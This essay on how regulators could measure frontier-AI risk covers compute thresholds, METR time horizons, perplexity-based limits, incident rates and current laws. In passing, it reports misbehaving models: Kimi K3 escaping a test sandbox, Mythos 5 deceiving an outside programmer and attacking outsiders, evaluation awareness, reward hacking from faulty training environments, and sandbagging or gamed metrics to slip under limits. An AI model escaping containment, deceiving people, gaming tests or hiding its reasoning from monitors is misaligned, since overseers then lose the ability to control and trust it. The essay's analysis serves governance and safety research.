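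Regulators used health studies, such as the one of schoolchildren in Chattanooga, to set limits on pollution in the air, and then measured grams at the tailpipe rather than running a health study for every model of car. Uplift trials could serve the same purpose for AI if researchers ran one every year or two and checked which cheaper tests had predicted the result. So far the cheaper tests have predicted results poorly. UK AISI's trends report says that AI systems are up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on laboratory problems, but novices with similar advice finished no more often than those without it. Heavier users of AI also did no better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship.

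### Removing a dangerous ability

Safeguards offer less protection on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested. Nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. Besides adding safeguards, the developer can release a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

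The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model's hacking ability had grown along with this training. Moonshot therefore removed security-related data at two stages while keeping general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each. The figures below are Moonshot's, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

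| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, data left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The comparison is valuable because it isolates the effect of removing the data, but that effect is modest. Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier also considers the reduction more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. General coding skill and hacking skill overlap, so removing much more of one would probably damage the other.

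A score like this has a clear definition, and lower scores are possible, but it is hard to verify. Moonshot wrote and ran the test, and outsiders would need the unreleased version of the model to check the 90.5% figure, though they can test the released version themselves. In July the British and American governments' testing institutes published their own results for the earlier model, with margins of error, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Inspectors would also have to test an open-weight model after further training, because anyone who downloads it can try to restore the missing knowledge.

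The link to harm is uncertain because defenders use the same skill to find flaws and fix them. Moonshot's stated principle is that open models should not extend what AI can do in hacking, and it did not aim for a particular score. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If that rule were a legal limit, it would become more permissive every time a closed model improved.

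### Why a rate needs a denominator

Regulators could avoid these proxies by counting the harm itself. As with misbehaviour in tests, a rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of such a denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI incidents double in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether systems are failing more often, people are reporting more of the failures, or twice as many people are using AI.

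Driverless cars are the exception because their operators know how many miles the cars drive and American rules require operators to report crashes. Regulators can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, places and years. The mile works as a unit of exposure because a car records it whether or not anything goes wrong, and because every mile carries some risk of a crash. That risk differs between city streets and empty highways, but regulators can compare similar roads. They can also use crashes per mile to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

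Vehicle emissions are measured per mile, but most uses of AI have no equivalent denominator. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people, it could be the number of fakes made or the number of people who see them, but nobody counts either. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to manage job applications, but employers do not have to disclose how many decisions AI influences.

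Hospitals keep better records, but they still have to choose a denominator. Suppose AI was active in 2,000 patient visits, and 10 of those patients came to harm. Doctors responded to 8,000 AI recommendations during the visits, and the software produced 200,000 outputs, most of which nobody saw. The rate of harm is 0.5% per visit, 0.125% per recommendation or 0.005% per output. A company that could choose its own denominator would probably choose outputs. None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm, because some of the patients might have come to harm anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare all the patients treated with AI to similar patients treated without it.

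Incident reporting mostly counts failures, without the number of uses or tests needed to calculate a failure rate. The OECD's monitor has catalogued thousands of AI incidents and hazards. A typical entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), has a short AI-written summary that names the model and its developer, describes how it got out of a closed test environment, and notes that no direct harm occurred. The entry also explains why the monitor classed the event as an incident or hazard, but does not give the number of similar tests in which the model stayed inside. Santoro is advising a project, run by the AI Incident Database and two research groups, that tries to add estimates of how widely each kind of system is used.

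AI developers already have some of the missing figures in their logs. UK AISI used similar logs to calculate a rate for its July incident. A regulator could require developers to report how many conversations their models hold or how many hours their agents work, and to let auditors check the totals. These totals would be enough to calculate a rate for harms that appear in the logs, such as an agent deleting a user's files. They would not be enough for harms that happen later and elsewhere, such as someone using a letter the model wrote to commit fraud.

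Rates of rare events are hard to estimate even with a good denominator. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

The record for catastrophes is much shorter. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years, and no chatbot has caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. If the risk had been constant, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three disasters in four years, or 0.75 a year. Measuring the risk per conversation makes this limit look lower but doesn't change it. If people had held a trillion conversations in that time, the limit would be three disasters per trillion conversations, which is still 0.75 a year at 250 billion conversations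 a year.

The risk has also changed over time, because today's models can do things that models four years ago could not. A model released last month has only one month of relevant history. Near misses, such as Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, happen often enough to track, much as nuclear regulators track reactor shutdowns. A rising rate would be a good reason to investigate, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

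## Regulating by capability or computing power instead

A regulator that can't measure a model's inclinations or the harm it does can still measure its capabilities and the computing power used to train it. Existing AI laws use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Evaluators estimate the length of task that a model can finish, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. These all measure capability or something that tends to increase it. The case for using them is that a model's inclinations can't lead to a disaster if the model is too weak to cause one.

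### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. Researchers usually call them FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. One way to count them starts from the model's design. A language model learns from text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Two of the six go into predicting the token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore

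C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.) An invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other way is to calculate the total from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, the total is again about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor with access to the developer's records could check one count against the other, much as an emissions laboratory checks its exhaust measurements against fuel consumption.

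The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, so the invented model would come under the European rule but not the two American ones. All three laws use their thresholds to choose which developers to regulate, not to limit what they may build. Developers who cross a threshold take on duties, mostly to plan for risks and report on them.

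Compute works well for deciding which developers to regulate. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Very large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small firms without anyone having to examine their work.

### Why the same threshold catches less each year

Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. These estimates are very uncertain, and changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift them by nearly a factor of ten.

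If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value each year, a level that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below the American thresholds. If it falls to a tenth each year, the same level would take 10²⁴ operations in 2026, which is below the European threshold as well.

There is now direct evidence that the American threshold is too high to cover every leading model. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure, so anyone applying the thresholds from public information would have misclassified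 some models.

Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Based on Epoch AI's range, that would restore the original coverage for one to a few years. Each cut also extends coverage to developers who use compute less efficiently and whose models are well behind the frontier.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of ability because models are trained in stages. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. California's law counts the computing operations in both stages, and the EU's takes a similar approach. But an operation in one stage may add much more ability than an operation in the other, so two models with equal totals can differ widely in ability. Models also often do better, without further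 training, when they reason for longer before answering.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), thinks that a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ operations. He says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run.

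Lawmakers have tried to add a second test to the compute threshold. An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause before the final vote. The EU's law lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users. Both approaches require somebody to assess performance, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

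### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance in hours. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same set. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

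P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and k equal to 1, the model would succeed at 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

The hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes. A horizon of eight hours means that a model has even odds of completing eight-hour tasks like the ones in the set, not that it can do any job that fills a working day.

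The time horizon of frontier models was about one hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold every year. If a regulator proposed a ceiling at twice today's level, at that rate models would reach it in less than four months, well before most agencies could finish a consultation.

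The update's title ends with a warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For example, in March this year METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. A court could not have used this estimate to decide whether the model complied with a 20-hour ceiling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the task set had few very long tasks, that METR had more often guessed than measured how long people would need for them, and that the model was close to solving everything in the set.

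New tasks fix this for a time, but they get more expensive as models improve. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, evaluators will need tasks of around 270 hours by late 2027, each of which would take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks.

A single time horizon also covers only some kinds of work. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A ceiling measured on programming tasks could therefore be strict for a model that only writes software well and lax for one that is unusually good at persuading people.

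A legal ceiling on the horizon would also reverse developers' incentives. They now want high benchmark scores, but under a ceiling they would want, and could train, a model that did badly on the regulator's tasks and well on everything else.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

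perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Laboratories publish the average itself, which is called the log-perplexity or loss.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and assigns "really" a probability of 10%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, the loss, is 2.30, and the exponential of the loss, the perplexity, is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the three words 20%, 50% and 8% would have a perplexity of 5. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero.

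Raschka points out that this measures prediction, not success at tasks. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at tasks, because predicting text well often requires knowledge. A model that can complete the last line of a proof, for example, has probably learnt some mathematics.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models (models that have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning), which are normally secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify publishing them.

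GPT-4, from 2023, had a loss of about 0.91 (a perplexity of 2.48) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, has a loss of 0.761 (2.14), and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732 (2.08). Private code is a sensible choice because a model cannot have memorised it from the internet, but it also prevents other companies from running the test.

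Three METR researchers, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. OpenAI says that its sample of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the measurement method may have caused the bend in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is possible but doubts it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

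Pachocki argues for using perplexity because it has stayed informative, while ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models do well on them. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, he also associates GPT-4's level with the first productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

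Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he does not know what they will be. A loss in this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would reach this range two and a half to four months after its November model. Pachocki also expects such models to recognise tests more often, and today's methods of auditing alignment to work less well on them.

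He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

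Only one half of the proposal therefore has a unit of measurement. Laboratories already report the loss to three decimal places, but no scale exists for the ability to understand and monitor a model, only examples of what progress might look like. Abu-Fadel also notes that Pachocki did not set the first limit or the first milestone, or say who would check compliance. OpenAI staff replied to early criticism by saying that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal.

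OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November, which The Next Web covered in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each of which could be passed only with proof of adequate safeguards. They also suggested perplexity as the measure but gave no number.

The parties to the dispute over the 1975 exhaust limits agreed on the unit of measurement but disagreed about the number. The AI laboratories have a candidate unit and generally agree that some limit would be wise, but Anthropic's reply to the essay four days later was mostly about whether the unit is the right one.

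### Gains that the loss does not show

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses from its first Claude model onwards and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He also gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The simplest is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

His best evidence comes from OpenAI's figures. The table lists them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

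| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but are 22 points apart in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models with near-identical losses scored about 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum. A limit on loss would therefore probably not limit capability.

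These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was barely improving. The AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Since early 2026 the loss has been falling quickly again, so it may now be a better guide. But 机器之心 reports that METR also found that the capability index had not sped up nearly as much as the loss. A regulator could not have converted one measure into the other from 2023 to 2025, when capability rose while the loss barely changed, or in 2026, when the two have changed at different rates.

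Mowshowitz says perplexity leaves out "at least half the picture" for this reason, but he still finds it highly useful and wants every frontier laboratory to publish its scores. Cotra, whom he quotes, calls it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Neither position conflicts much with Kaplan's, since Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to decide what to do next.

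### Two laboratories, two rulers

Anthropic's newest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Each laboratory tests on its own private data and in its own units, so the threefold difference does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. Only the shapes of the two loss curves are comparable.

Part of the difference comes from how each company divides text into tokens. In the earlier example, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 2%. Suppose another model splits the word into "choc" and "olate", gives the first piece 2%, and then gives the second 100%. Its predictions are equally good, but the same total of 6.91 is now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.73 and the perplexity from 10 to 5.6. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI,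 which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

Both laboratories can easily correct this part by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. The two models in the example then have the same loss, about 0.31 per character. Emissions regulators made a similar change when they replaced parts per million with grams per mile.

Choosing the test text is harder. Code is more predictable than conversation, and one company's code may be more predictable than another's. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had trained on and that was no more similar to one developer's private data than to another's. If regulators published the text, it would soon end up in somebody's training data, so they would have to keep it secret and replace it often. Each time, they would have to run old models on both versions to connect the two scales, as engineers ran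 fleets of cars through both the old and new exhaust tests when the test changed.

### A figure that nobody buys

Lower loss means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum loss. A developer close to the limit would want its model to have a high loss on the test.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the pretraining loss look worse, with almost no downside. They normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could also add a second training objective, use a different method of generating text, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, and an engineer might make some of these changes for innocent reasons. Customers wouldn't complain, because they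 never see the pretraining loss.

He thinks a capability score taken after training is harder to lower artificially, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie. He may be too confident. A developer could train a model to fail only on the kinds of task in the index, and most of its customers might not notice.

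Davidmanheim and Zach Stein-Perlman disagree on the first point. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, although easy to sabotage deliberately. Stein-Perlman, in a comment on the same post, expects that developers could raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Carmakers in the 1970s had no such option, because they could change the grams of pollutant collected in the bag only by changing the exhaust, even if only for the length of the test.

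### Where a limit on pretraining would push developers

The third objection is about alignment. If only pretraining were capped, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring error in one of them can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Kaplan links some of the company's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

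He supports this with scores from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through the same later training. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining did better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness of the four, so some of its advantage may come from recognising the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to establish a rule.

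OpenAI, by contrast, is worried about lower loss. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but he replies that monitors can improve along with the models. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could lower capability and also worsen alignment.

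He proposes replacing the single limit with several measurements: a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have laboratories keep tracking loss. He supports a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a leading model before using it for AI research. Applying that rule would require only counting days and defining "leading", and the wait would give evaluators some time with the model.

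### Who could check the figure

Nobody outside an AI laboratory can obtain its base models, whereas anyone could obtain a Volkswagen to test. Reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions, so outsiders cannot determine the pretraining loss by testing the released product. Time horizons are easier for outsiders to measure, since METR can test any public model. But these limits are meant to restrain development, and the most capable models are not public. Anthropic's strongest internal model scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

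An inspector would therefore have to work inside the company. METR did something close to this in autumn 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal data, to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

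Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

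Anthropic's reason has some merit. A grams-per-mile figure does very little to help a rival carmaker build an engine, but details of why a laboratory's research is speeding up may be exactly what a competitor needs. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing those details could speed it up further. Emissions regulators could let the two sides' experts argue over the data in open court, whereas an AI regulator would probably need inspectors with a duty of confidentiality and the power to publish findings that the company disliked.

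However, this secrecy can change. Commenting on OpenAI's figures in November, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin said he suspected that METR's full report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. Within two weeks, Anthropic voluntarily published its loss curve. Companies can evidently publish the loss without much harm, even if they cannot safely publish the methods behind it.

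Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures such as the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. To enforce a limit on loss, they would also have to confirm that the base model they tested was the one that became the product. EPA had the same problem with prototypes and production cars, and addressed it by testing cars taken from the assembly line.

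### What a cap on capability would achieve

A cap on capability treats every model as if it might be misaligned, which is a reasonable precaution when nobody can tell which ones are. A model can hide its inclinations from a test of behaviour, but a cap still limits what it can do. A cap would also limit misuse, since a weak model is less help to a criminal. Even an imperfect cap is safer than a certificate of alignment that a model could earn by recognising the test.

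A model under a cap on capability or computing power may still behave badly, and the capped figure would not show it. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 did. Their general-release counterparts, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, have pretraining losses of 0.250 and 0.248, so a limit on loss would have treated the two generations almost identically. Even if evaluation awareness accounts for part of the improvement, a regulator would have wanted to know about a difference of that size and could not have learned of it from loss or compute.

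It is also unclear where to put the cap. Health researchers could give regulators in the 1970s at least a rough idea of how illness changed with pollution, but there is no similar estimate of how danger changes with perplexity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers can set a cap slightly beyond today's models as a precaution, but they cannot yet say how much danger a fall from 0.73 to 0.70 would add.

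Stein-Perlman argues that research would continue beneath any limit of this kind. Laboratories would keep finding more efficient methods, and the first company to pass the limit, or anyone who stole the methods, could then advance very suddenly. He would prefer to cap laboratories' compute or delay the use of new models.

Emissions limits fall over time, and a carmaker uses the same test to show that it has met each new one. The limits that Pachocki describes would rise, allowing more capable models as people got better at overseeing them. Each time, somebody would have to decide whether oversight had improved enough to raise the limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone has a way to get strong evidence that going further is safe, or will find one soon. Until someone does, developers can measure how close they are to the limit, but they can't measure whether it is safe to exceed it.

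## What the law asks for where there is no number

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier models, but none limits how often a model may misbehave or how likely it may be to cause a disaster. Their rules are mostly management-based. A developer has to write down how it will find and control its models' risks, follow that plan, and report serious incidents. The developer also chooses the level of risk at which it must act.

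### California's SB 53

California's law contains several numbers. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, places the heaviest duties on developers that cross the 10²⁶ compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

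These numbers determine which developers the law covers and how large a disaster must be to count, but not how likely it must be. One developer could treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as material and another could ignore it, and the law's text would not settle which was right.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One of them is "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, so the developer sets the thresholds. It must comply with the framework and review it every year. It can relax the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of the vetoed SB 1047.

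The provision closest to alignment gives developers 15 days to report a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported. Developers do not have to report how much their models were used, so nobody will be able to calculate a rate from the totals. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 deceived an outside programmer and not its developer, so the same conduct would probably not count as deception under this provision.

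### How New York dropped a limit on risk

New York came closer to regulating a result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, but the law did not define how much risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

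The ban was a performance standard without a number, like the rule that trackside vegetation must not become a fire hazard. When Hochul signed the bill, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators could have met that objection by stating how much risk was too much, but they instead repealed the text and copied most of California's law.

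The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains neither the ban nor the duty to keep repeatable test records. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The two laws differ more in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and California gives them 15 days. New York also creates an office that can make further rules, which Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says could include additional reporting requirements. The office might restore the requirement for test records.

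New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the December version of the law. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments, a carmaker could face the same $1 million penalty for selling 100 cars that exceeded emissions limits.

A developer can violate the law by failing to comply with its own framework. This gives developers' promises legal force, but it also rewards them for promising little. A company that misses a strict threshold it set for itself risks a fine, while a competitor with the same model and a looser threshold does not.

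### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do so. The code is voluntary, and its opening section states that following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act (Zacherl's *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial edition). According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's duties on these developers from 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

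The code goes further than either American law. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must sort each major risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The definitions may also include the model's propensities, so a tier could include a measure of alignment, but none is required. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold the model back until the risk becomes acceptable.

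The code does not set the tiers, the acceptable level or the size of the margin. It also lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer might therefore measure a capability precisely, call the resulting risk "moderate", and comply.

According to a LexisNexis news note, the third draft of the code, in March 2025, removed an earlier draft's key performance indicators to give developers more room in how they met the code's aims.

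The final version of the code lets developers choose how much risk to accept, but they must choose in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the advance commitment as an advantage because developers cannot quietly raise the level when a promising model turns out to exceed it. An outsider can check compliance by comparing dates. The code also gives independent evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and in most cases it bars developers from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

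### Standards that describe a process

All three regimes allow technical standards to fill in the detail. The two American laws require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Developers in Europe can rely on the code of practice until a formal European standard covers the same duties.

The standards developers can cite are also mostly about management. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both cover how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and review its work. A company can satisfy both without showing that its models misbehave less than anyone else's.

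Work on testing standards is at an earlier stage. MLCommons's comparison of a system's safety with and without an attack is still a draft. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that NIST has found that validated methods and even common terms for monitoring models already in use are only beginning to emerge. A law that refers to "standards" today therefore mostly directs developers to more planning and documentation.

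### When a plan is the right kind of rule

Lawmakers may have chosen management-based rules because they had no number, but there is also a positive case for them. Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 paper bases the choice between kinds of regulation on two facts about an industry. If the government can measure the harm that firms cause at a reasonable cost, it should set a performance standard. If it can't, but the firms are similar, it can tell them all to use the same equipment or methods. Management-based regulation is for industries where such measurement isn't possible and the firms differ.

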